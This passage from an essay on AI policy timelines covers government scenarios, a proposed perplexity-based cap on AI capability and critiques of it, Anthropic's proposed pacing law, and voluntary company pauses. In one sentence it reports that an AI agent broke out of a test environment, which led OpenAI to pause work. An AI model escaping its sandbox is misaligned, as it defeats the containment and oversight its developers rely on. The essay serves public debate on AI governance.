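The office gives no probabilities. It also assumes that the British government does nothing in response to AI, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. Plan A assumes the opposite about America. So neither shows how an ordinary democracy would behave, with some good decisions, some bad ones and a lot of delay.

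Even in the Take-Off scenario, people would have some leverage in 2030, because the scenarios measure AI by cognitive tasks and an economy would probably still need people for most physical work. But AI may advance sooner than the scenario assumes. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

The office wrote its previous scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, although departments could use them earlier. By June 2026 it had to replace them because AI, investment and international politics had changed so much. Detailed laws could go out of date as quickly.

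### Limits proposed by AI companies

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents the limits as a way to keep people in control while continuing to build smarter AI. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

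To compare models, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = 2^(average of log₂(1/p))

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so companies might agree, for example, not to go below 4 until they could reliably monitor what their models were doing.

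Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is better than counting computing power alone. Companies keep finding ways to get more from the same computers, which a limit on computing power would not cover.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw problems with using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve problems. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models more capable through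 more reinforcement learning.

A perplexity limit could be bad for workers. Companies might put less effort into making models more intelligent and more into reinforcement learning, which they use to train AI to finish whole jobs, and this would make the models better at replacing staff.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal also lacks a first limit, an inspector and a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Even if those gaps were filled, the proposal would do little to delay people becoming economically redundant. Employers can replace people once machines do the work as well and more cheaply, and a limit on how far AI may exceed people could take effect only after that. The proposal might matter sooner if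 people lost the ability to monitor AI before it surpassed them, because OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on monitoring.

Anthropic's plan could take effect earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and resident inspectors, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. The law would slow the step from automated coding to automated research, because automated research could otherwise bring forward the automation of everything else. Amodei considers a full pause neither possible nor desirable, but suggests that even an extra year or two would be valuable for safety. The proposal would not stop companies from using existing models to replace workers.

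AI companies have shown that they can pause development for short periods. According to Constantin, OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a test environment. Anthropic has also delayed training, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). OpenAI said its pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That pause lasted 11 days, whereas political reform usually takes years.

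Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. A coordinated slowdown could preserve that lead. Amodei accepts that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination, partly for legal reasons. A slowdown would then require its own legislation, and passing it would use up some of the time the slowdown was meant to gain.

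A proposal to gain time might be easier to pass than a plan to redistribute shares in AI companies. Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* reports that 57% of American voters want more government oversight of AI even if it slows progress. But so far, few Americans base their vote on AI.

In the worked example, two extra years would make no difference, because no window would become long enough for a reform that didn't already fit, though they would help a little with a more realistic spread of dates. Five extra years would raise the chance of success from 72% to 82%, because the 12-year reform would then fit into a 13-year window. If the government delayed starting by those five years, the chance would fall back to 72%.
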